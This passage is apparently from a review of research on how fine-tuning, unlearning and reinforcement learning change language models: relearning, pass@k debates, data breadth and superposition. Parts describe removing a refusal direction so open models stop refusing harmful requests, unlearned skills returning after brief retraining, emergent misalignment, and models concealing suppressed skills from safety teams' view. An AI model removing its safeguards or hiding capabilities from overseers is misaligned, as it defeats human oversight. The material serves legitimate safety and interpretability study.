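| Gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 36.3% | 70.5% | 58.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
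| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 9.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| NPO | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 37.8% | 57.0% | 45.6% |

(The first row gives the original scores.)

The learning rate made the biggest difference. After 100 requests of gradient ascent, the model recovered fully at the two lower rates and hardly at all at the highest. Adding a KL penalty on the material to be kept did not prevent the collapse, but with the gentler objective the model partly recovered. The effect of the number of requests is less certain, because Xu and colleagues matched the amount of retraining to the amount of forgotten data, so the model with six requests got much less retraining than the others.

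Accuracy after unlearning was a poor guide to recovery. In two cases it was nearly the same, at 9.1% and 9.0%, but later accuracy was 80.0% in the first and 1.7% in the second. Changes in the model's activations predicted recovery better. With gradient ascent and 100 requests, the average shift in activations, measured using their main directions of variation, was about 10 to 12 at the two lower learning rates and 133 at the highest.

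At the highest rate, the model also lost nearly everything it was meant to keep, so its collapse is hardly a successful deletion. A model that damaged might be slow to learn any subject. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues found what they call "seemingly irreversible" forgetting with less damage to the model's other abilities. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after retraining on unrelated data. But that retraining included none of the forgotten material, and in their main experiments as little as a tenth of it was enough to restore performance.

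Lee, Foote and colleagues came closer to real removal. They damaged an unlearned model by shrinking its weights and mixing in random noise, then trained it to copy the outputs it gave before the damage. The more of the old weights they replaced, the more slowly the forgotten skill returned. At the strongest setting, the model relearned about as slowly as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60–80% as much compute. For Korean, resistance to relearning increased roughly in line with the share of weights replaced, and even 20% made a noticeable difference. For multiplication and division, resistance didn't improve meaningfully until around 55%.

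The Korean results suggest that there need not be a sharp line between a suppressed capability and an erased one. The head start in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* faded gradually too. Nobody has shown when it would disappear in ordinary fine-tuning of a large language model. The experiments so far don't provide a learning rate or number of steps that would carry over between models. In real models, short runs at low learning rates have usually been reversible. The clear failures to recover came after training aggressive enough to wreck most of the model's other abilities too.

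## Breadth of pretraining and fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can affect two models differently because of their data, even with the same learning rate and number of steps. The breadth of the pretraining data affects whether a model already has a skill that fine-tuning can use, while the breadth of the fine-tuning data affects whether the model has to learn the intended task or can do well with a narrow shortcut. Real language models have broad pretraining by definition, but researchers often fine-tune them on data nearly as uniform as a testbed's.

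### How much exposure does reinforcement learning need?

In the counting testbed, a model that had barely practised counting b in pretraining could still learn it from ordinary fine-tuning, which supplies the right answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies only a score. The model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and gives each one a weight of

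A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the answer's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one of six answers is right, it gets a weight of 2.24 and the others get −0.45. If all six are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question. It therefore has to succeed occasionally before RL can help.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much pretraining this takes. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems. Each problem starts as a graph of quantities linked by arithmetic operations, which a template turns into a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. The team could vary a problem's difficulty (the number of operations) separately from its context (the template). They counted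 an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also right.

In one experiment, the pretraining data contained zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations but school problems with only two. RL then used both contexts equally, at all difficulties. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to generalize to harder school problems. With 1%, they learned to solve even school problems with 20 operations, at least when given 128 tries.

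The 1% threshold did not hold in every experiment. In a second, school problems made up 0.1% of pretraining but covered every difficulty, and the models handled them well even after RL on zoo problems alone. In a third, simple school problems made up 1% of pretraining, which was not enough when RL included almost no school problems. Raising the share of school problems in the RL data to 10% increased success within 128 tries by more than 76 percentage points.

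It is also unclear whether the share or the amount of relevant pretraining data matters, because the experiments changed both together. If the shares refer to tokens, 1% of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is 100 million. A model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens would see 100 million tokens from a subject that made up only 0.001% of its data. The 1% figure therefore can't be carried over to a real language model.

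### Harder problems and mid-training

To test whether RL can extend a skill, Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 tries, these models sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost never solved any with 15 to 20. RL on the 11-to-14 range improved many-try success on both groups by up to 42%. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations produced little learning, as the formula for A would suggest. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved only single-try accuracy, but many-try success was already close to 100%.

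They also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL that keeps the pretraining objective but uses data closer to the final task. For a fixed amount of computation, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hard, unfamiliar problems. A lot of mid-training followed by a little RL gave the best single-try accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while problems with 15 to 20 operations needed more RL. With at least about four times as much computation, RL alone had the highest many-try success on the hardest problems, so mid-training's advantage there may hold only when computation is limited.

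### Does RL add abilities or amplify old ones?

A dispute about RL in real language models closely resembles the one about wrappers. Some researchers think RL makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, and others think it can add new ones. Much of the argument is about a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If a single answer is right with probability p,

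pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose RL raises a model's chance of solving some problem in one try from 1% to 50%. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries rises only from 92% to almost 100%, so the original model could already solve the problem when measured over 256 tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RL only amplifies abilities the base model already has. Their RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one try per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 tries. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

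A base model with enough tries can guess a numerical answer, so Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a correct answer only if an automated judge also accepted the reasoning. By this measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of its 32-billion-parameter base model up to 1,024 tries on two years of AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. On two easier benchmarks the advantage was much less clear, and on Minerva there was none. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) instead proposes counting a problem as solved only if a set proportion of the answers are right.

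Guessing can't explain all of the base models' correct answers, however. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Base models also overtook RL-trained models on programming tasks, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. Wen and colleagues used a small reasoning model as their judge, and it might prefer solutions written in the style that RL encourages.

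A falling success rate over many tries can also hide new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 tries. During RL, the model began to solve some of them, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. The newly solved problems are not strong evidence of new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

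Another experiment restricted RL to problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. Given many tries per problem, the trained model then did better than the base model on difficult benchmarks. But training on those problems could only discourage wrong answers, since there were no right ones to reward. The model may have spread its attempts over solutions it could already produce.

### A small difference in the text

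Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at which parts of the answers matter. They built a hybrid that writes each token with the base model unless the RL-trained model's first choice differs, in which case it uses that choice. The table shows the percentage of 120 AIME problems solved in at least one of k tries.

| Model | 1 try | 16 tries | 64 tries | 256 tries |
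|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

In the main run, the hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the RL model but recovered 90.5% of RL's gain in single-try accuracy. Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of that gain. At the level of text, RL's effect looks like a wrapper around the base model.

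But the RL-trained model still had to pick the right token for each place. When the team inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule instead, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. RL could have taught or sharpened the skill of choosing when to stop and check. The result also doesn't show where the weights changed, because changing every weight could still alter only 4% of the tokens.

### Teaching real models an invented task

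Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that both sides of the dispute are right about different tasks. In their account, RL amplifies abilities that pretraining has covered well and adds new abilities when a task is slightly too hard for the model. This is plausible but hard to check on ordinary mathematics, because outsiders don't know how much of it was in the Qwen models' pretraining data.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, avoided this problem by teaching three small real models an invented task. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping past 9 so that 9 becomes 2. Each test problem chains two to four of these operations. After supervised training on the separate operations, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test chains in 64 tries. Some copies then trained on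 100 or 300 examples of chains before RL. The table shows single-try accuracy before and after RL.

| Example chains before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Having the separate skills was not enough for either Qwen model. Gemma may not be an exception, because Qu found afterwards that it had already solved six of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 tries, and those few successes may have been enough to start the learning. Real models therefore also seem to need occasional success, as in the word-problem testbed, although the task is still artificial.

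The same study shows that testing an old skill in isolation can miss it. Some models were trained on adding three only as a step within 300 example chains. They scored close to zero when tested on that operation alone, but did it correctly within some longer solutions.

Studies of more ordinary mathematics have found similar results. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by RL on two separate skills usually failed when a problem required both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models with 4 to 30 billion parameters practised on pairs of linked problems and got better at chains of three, with the 30-billion-parameter model improving from 58% to 78%.

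Fine-tuning should rely more on amplifying existing abilities in real models than in a testbed pretrained on few skills, because a web-trained model has more partial solutions to strengthen. For tasks that are nearly absent from the real model's pretraining data, results from a testbed with low pretraining exposure may be more applicable.

### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

The breadth of fine-tuning data is easier to study in real models, because researchers choose the data themselves. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Minder also led the crosscoder study of chat-tuning, with a partly different team. The team trained 20 of the organisms itself, on synthetic documents containing false facts, such as bad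 advice on baking cakes. The other 13 came from other researchers' earlier studies. Six of those had been trained on harmful advice that made them behave badly more generally, six concealed a secret word in a guessing game, and one, trained on lists of numbers, had learned to love cats.

Suppose fine-tuning only changed how a model answers questions about cakes. Its activations on an article about football should then be almost the same as the original model's. To check, the team ran both models on 10,000 random web texts and calculated the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

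δⱼ = average of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ)

Here h is the residual stream in the middle layer at token j. They then interpreted δⱼ by inserting it into a simple prompt to see which words the model then predicted, and by adding it to the model's activations while it generated text. For the model trained on false baking facts, the first method gave "Culinary" as the most likely word. Under the second, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a method for baking a cake.

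Using these traces and five questions to each organism, another language model identified the general topic or purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. Without the traces, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

### Overfitting to uniform data

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always favoring cake words. It doesn't need to learn when cakes are relevant, because the training data has no documents on other topics, where favoring those words would make its predictions worse.

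The researchers tested for overfitting by replacing the part of the tuned model's activation along δⱼ with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models, so the constant shift along δⱼ had helped the models predict those documents. In a Qwen and a Llama model, predictions of ordinary web text improved, as expected if the shift was overfitting. The Gemma result was harder to interpret, because replacing activations in unrelated directions also harmed that model.

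The team tested breadth more directly by adding up to 80,000 unrelated web texts to the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Even 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the language model could no longer reliably identify the topic.

The drawback was that the models learned the false facts less well. This effect was strongest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the traces fell to baseline after only 4,000 web texts. Part of that drop could be because the model had learned less. Qwen and Gemma lost less of what they had learned, so their results are better evidence that variety itself reduces the trace.

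### When a real model is an unrealistic testbed

Ordinary chat-tuning, which covers many subjects and kinds of request, left little or no readable trace. But when Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues took chat models further tuned on a narrow topic and compared them with the base models from before chat-tuning, the topic was still easy to identify. A short period of uniform training had obscured the effects of the much broader training before it. They warn against treating such narrowly tuned models as realistic stand-ins for broad fine-tuning, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

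The breadth of the fine-tuning data matters for the claim that fine-tuning makes localized changes. Kassem and colleagues, who studied many of the same kinds of model organism, write that the effects usually concentrate in one or two crosscoder features. They give this as a reason for examining only the top three features, so it isn't a separate measurement. But if they are right, narrow fine-tuning of a large real model can appear to confirm the testbed's localization result because the data were narrow too. Broad chat-tuning of the same model might give a different result.

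In the GPT-2 toxicity experiment, Lee and colleagues used a single probe to produce all the toxic training text. DPO created an offset with roughly the same direction on every prompt, which resembles the constant lean in the model organisms. The uniform training data could explain this consistency at least as well as anything specific to DPO. They measured the offset on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, so it may not appear on unrelated text.

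### Planted and natural shortcuts

The constant lean towards cakes and the planted correlation in the counting testbed both allow a simple rule that works on all the fine-tuning data and fails elsewhere. A little variety also weakened both. When a fifth of the counting strings broke the pattern, models with enough pretraining exposure kept counting b correctly.

However, counting occurrences of a and adding one reuses an old skill and depends on the input, whereas leaning towards cakes needs no calculation. The varied counting strings also directly contradicted the shortcut, while general web text only shows the model that not everything is about cakes. Adding web text is not a substitute for counterexamples, because it would not correct a spurious pattern within the baking documents.

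Natural datasets contain patterns closer to the planted one. In SNLI and MultiNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The contradictory sentences contain an unusual number of negative words such as "nobody", so a model can often guess the label without comparing the two sentences. This shortcut closely resembles Jain and colleagues' example of judging film reviews by their negative words.

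Mathematics datasets such as GSM8K and MATH can offer a milder shortcut, because a program that looks for the answer in a box or between tags also rewards the model for using the right format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short RL runs mostly taught formatting, while a further 2,000 steps also improved reasoning somewhat. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, RL corrected 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had got wrong on its most likely answer but solved within 64 tries. Chen, Zheng and colleagues likewise found that accepting a correct answer in any box raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. Learning the format can therefore produce a large gain in accuracy with little change to the underlying skill, although it is not a false rule like "count a and add one".

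### How much can breadth explain?

Differences in data breadth could make a testbed result fail to transfer in either direction. A broadly pretrained model may preserve and reuse a skill that a testbed model would have had to learn from scratch. Broad fine-tuning data may also remove the shortcut that kept the change small in the testbed, so that fine-tuning no longer just adds a wrapper around existing capabilities.

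The word-problem experiments show that pretraining exposure can determine whether RL works at all, but they used only small synthetic models. The mixing experiment shows that variety in fine-tuning data changes the activations of real models, but it measured traces of the topic, not whether an old skill survived or how many components changed. Breadth is therefore a well-supported reason for caution when comparing studies, but a less certain explanation for any particular mismatch. For example, the arithmetic circuits in Pythia changed during fine-tuning on narrow data, so broad fine-tuning data can't explain the change, but limited pretraining exposure to arithmetic could.

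## Model size and superposition

Apart from their data, the most obvious difference between testbeds and real language models is size. The counting model of Jain and colleagues has about 3 million parameters, GPT-2 medium has 355 million and Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion. Superposition is one possible reason that size alone might change how fine-tuning works. A model trained on web text has far more features to represent than its layers have dimensions, so the features have to overlap, and changing one can disturb others.

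### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions but needs to store three features, a, b and c. The best it can do is to point them 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.50, 0.87), c = (−0.50, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. When only a is present, the readings are 1 for a and −0.5 for b and c. The later layer can treat negative readings as zero, so the scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together. When a and b occur together, the reading for each is only 0.5.

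Suppose fine-tuning suppresses a by adding −0.4a to every activation. The reading for a falls by 0.4, but the readings for b and c each rise by 0.2. Any shift that left both b and c unchanged would have to be perpendicular to both, which is impossible in two dimensions. In three dimensions, the features could all be perpendicular to each other, and training could suppress a without changing the readings for b or c.

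Compiled models resemble the three-dimensional case, so an edit to one variable has no direct effect on the rest. Lindner and colleagues also compressed a compiled model into fewer dimensions to study superposition. Fine-tuning the same compiled model with and without compression would be a good way to isolate its effect.

### How densely real models pack features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained small networks to compress a long list of features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct it. With weak superposition, a network stores only the most common features and drops the rest. With strong superposition, it stores them all, with some overlap. Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. If ν directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest dot product between any two of them, ignoring its sign, is at least

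κ = √[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))]

For three features in two dimensions, κ is 0.5, exactly the overlap in the example. With many more features than dimensions, κ approaches 1/√m.

Liu and colleagues tested real models by treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature and comparing the vectors that the output layer uses to score tokens. The models came from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) and had about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, as strong superposition predicts. This is good evidence that real models pack tokens densely, but weaker evidence about concepts such as toxicity, which a model may represent in its middle layers.

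The result also complicates the idea that features interfere more in larger models. If two features typically overlap by 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions, the overlap is about 0.031 in GPT-2 medium (1,024 dimensions) and 0.016 in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B (4,096 dimensions). Any two features would therefore interfere less in the larger model. But the larger model probably stores more features, and nobody knows how many, so its total interference could be larger or smaller.

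### Why a change would spread over many neurons

Suppose fine-tuning has to shift the reading along some direction d by an amount s. Neuron i can contribute if its value vector has a component cᵢ along d, because changing its coefficient by Δmᵢ then shifts the reading by cᵢΔmᵢ. The set of changes with the smallest total squared size is

Δmᵢ = s · cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ²

In a compiled model, cᵢ is zero for nearly every neuron, so one or two neurons have to make the whole change. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons. If their value vectors had length 1 and pointed in random directions, a typical cᵢ would be about 0.03. Each coefficient would need to change by about 0.0003 to shift the reading by 1. The total squared change would be about a hundredth of what a single, perfectly aligned neuron would need, and the side effects in other directions would largely cancel.

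A change confined to a few neurons in a testbed should therefore appear in a real model as many tiny shifts, even if their combined effect is a move along one direction. DPO produced roughly this pattern in GPT-2, but that result came before the prediction, so it is not an independent test.

The derivation assumes that training finds something close to the smallest sufficient change, which is only roughly true. It also doesn't need much superposition, because the value vectors only have to overlap with d, and even random vectors do that. A spread-out change is therefore weak evidence that a model stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

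### The same measurement in four models

If greater model size spreads DPO's changes across more neurons, a small group of toxic neurons should account for less of DPO's effect in larger models. Yang and colleagues measured this share for the 256 neurons closest to a toxicity probe and for the smaller group with a recognizably toxic word among their top ten tokens.

| Model | All MLP neurons | Share of DPO's effect from the 256 | Neurons with a toxic word | Share of DPO's effect from those |
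|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (355M) | 98,304 | 23.9% | 59 | 19.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 239,616 | 2.47% | 3 | 0.41% |
| Mistral-7B | 458,752 | 16.5% | 14 | 0.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 3.14% | 7 | 1.96% |

With the 256 neurons, the share falls, rises and falls again as the models get larger, so size alone can't explain the differences. The clearest comparison is between Mistral and Llama. Their MLPs have the same number of layers, width and activation function, yet the share is five times as high in Mistral.

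The two definitions also disagree about which of these models has the more influential toxic neurons. Mistral's share is well above Llama's with the 256 neurons and below it with the toxic-word neurons. (The toxic-word shares for the three larger models come from differences of 0.001 to 0.005 in the toxicity score, so their order means little.)

Using a fixed count of 256 neurons makes the comparison even harder, because 256 is a smaller fraction of a larger model. Mistral's toxic neurons have about 300 times the effect they would have if every neuron contributed equally. The ratio is 92 in GPT-2, 56 in Llama and 23 in Gemma. By this measure, GPT-2 no longer has the most concentrated change.

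Training strength may matter more than size here. DPO shifted the typical neuron's activation by 0.66% in Llama and 16.71% in Mistral, and the weight of the KL penalty ranged from 0.02 to 0.1 across models. Besides differing in size, GPT-2 is the oldest of the four models and the only one without gated MLPs, in which a second set of weights scales each neuron's output.

### Comparing sizes within one family

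A comparison within one model family would remove most of these differences. The Pythia models, for example, range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. A researcher could apply DPO to each model until toxicity had fallen by the same proportion, then patch the same percentage of neurons in each. If the toxic neurons' share of the effect fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest, size would be a much more plausible explanation.

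The closest available comparison concerns ordinary use rather than fine-tuning. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. The anonymous team tested 23 open models, including several sizes from each of four families.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
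| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every family, larger models use more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. Computation therefore becomes more spread out with size when measured by neuron count, but less spread out when measured by percentage. A fixed group of 256 neurons would be 1.8% of those needed per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 0.09% in the largest, so its share of any effect would probably shrink even if the mechanism stayed the same.

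Model family also has a large effect. The 2-billion-parameter Granite model needs more neurons per token than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Such differences between families could easily hide an effect of size in a comparison of GPT-2, Gemma, Mistral and Llama.

### Do real neurons hold unrelated concepts?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, list superposition among the field's core hypotheses. Cammarata directly challenged it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers had misread the early evidence and that most neurons do one understandable job. Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, and another 7% had two related ones. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis,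 and the percentages depend on how broadly one defines a job.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. However, inneratom-ai points out that this did not touch another block that is always active. When the team ranked all the active neurons together, 12% of them had to stay on to keep the loss within the same limit.

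A 2.9% rise in loss is large by the standards of fine-tuning. In GPT-2, DPO cut toxicity by 61% while raising the loss on Wikipedia text by only 2.3%. If an account of a model leaves out weak activations, it could therefore be accurate for most text and still miss everything that fine-tuning changed.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But one neuron can serve unrelated purposes at different times. For example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Training that suppressed this neuron to stop the model from discussing password cracking might also make the model slightly worse at discussing the Bible.

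They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. If this is typical, a model can distribute knowledge across many neurons without mixing it arbitrarily. A fine-tuning change could then spread over many neurons because they represent related concepts, and superposition would be only part of the explanation.

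### Simple directions in large models

Neurons spread across a model can still combine to produce a simple effect along one direction. Yang and colleagues subtracted a toxicity probe's direction from the last layer of each original model, at a strength that mostly preserved text quality. This reproduced 70% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 94% in Gemma, 50% in Mistral and 63% in Llama, far more in every model than the 256 toxic neurons reproduced.

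Refusal is a similar case. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took the difference between each model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions as a candidate refusal direction. Removing it from the residual stream largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The models included four sizes of Qwen, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, so a single direction still mediated refusal as the models grew.

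They could also build the removal into the weights. If r is the refusal direction, with length 1, each matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

W′ = W − r rᵀW

The edit is about as simple as possible in the activations, since it deletes one direction. But it alters matrices in every layer, so a comparison of the weights before and after would show differences almost everywhere.

The largest model studied in this way is probably GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) investigated why fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, and found several features linked to the bad behaviour. The most important, which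 they called a toxic persona feature, responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

### Does this rescue the localization claim?

These results support a weaker version of the localization claim, in which the change is confined to a few directions instead of a few neurons. The testbed result implies this weaker claim, because if deleting five neurons can undo a change, that change also fits within five directions in the layers where those neurons write. The weaker claim doesn't imply that the change is confined to a few neurons, since one direction can depend on a hundred thousand of them.

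The refusal results come closest to reproducing what Jain and colleagues saw when they deleted neurons. In both cases, a small intervention restored behaviour that training had suppressed, without any retraining. The safety of an openly released model depends little on whether an attacker has to delete five neurons or one direction.

But a direction that controls a behaviour need not be the one that fine-tuning changed. Yang and colleagues' subtraction worked on models before DPO, so it shows that the models already had a way to control toxicity, not that DPO used it. Directions are also easier to find than small groups of neurons, because a researcher can nearly always calculate some average difference between two sets of prompts. The evidence is convincing only when removing the direction changes the behaviour much more than removing a random one does, and leaves other abilities intact.

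One direction may not be enough even for toxicity, since GPT-2's toxic value vectors pointed in at least three directions. The weaker claim also seems to fit some changes better than others. Refusing, hesitating and adopting a persona are choices about how to respond, and a single direction could plausibly control each. A gain in skill may take more than one, as Hu and colleagues found with their reasoning model's accuracy.

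### What theory predicts about feature reuse

Theorists distinguish two learning regimes. In the lazy regime, a network's weights move so little that it keeps its existing features and only combines them differently. In the rich regime, the features themselves change. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, identify another regime in fine-tuning, nested feature selection, in which the network relies on a sparse subset of the features it learned in pretraining. They also show a direct tradeoff between the bias towards reusing old features and the bias towards using few features.

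Nested feature selection fits the persona result quite well, if "feature" means a direction rather than a neuron. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad examples seems to have amplified a few features the model already had. But the theory was not developed to explain language models, and it makes no direct prediction about model size.

Theory of the lazy regime indirectly predicts that changes should spread over more neurons as models grow. With some common ways of scaling the weights and the learning rate, each weight in a wider network has to move less to fit the same data, so the smallest-change formula applies more closely. Other ways of scaling keep the features changing even in very wide networks, so the effect isn't inevitable. The testbed results are also a reason for caution, because Jain and colleagues found localized wrappers most reliably at their smallest learning rate, where a simple preference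 for small changes might suggest the most spreading.

### What is known about frontier models

Evidence about how fine-tuning changes the most capable models is thin. The largest model in Yang and colleagues' neuron comparison had 8 billion parameters, and the largest in Hu and colleagues' work on adapters had 32 billion. Independent researchers can't repeat such experiments on closed models because they don't have the weights. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings is understood, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), though this is his judgement rather than a measurement.

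Anthropic can examine its own models in full, but its interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain them completely. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey, one of the two researchers behind the nested-feature theory, also reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

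Anthropic's observation would be expected if alignment training added a wrapper that becomes active only in familiar situations, or if it changed the model deeply but covered too few situations. We can't tell whether the older tendencies remained intact underneath without comparing the model's mechanisms before and after training. Nor is poor generalization a general rule for large models, since OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can also have broad effects.

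Outputs alone are becoming a less reliable way to tell whether a model retains a suppressed skill. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model like this could keep a suppressed skill, and even use it, without showing any sign of it in the text that a safety team reads.
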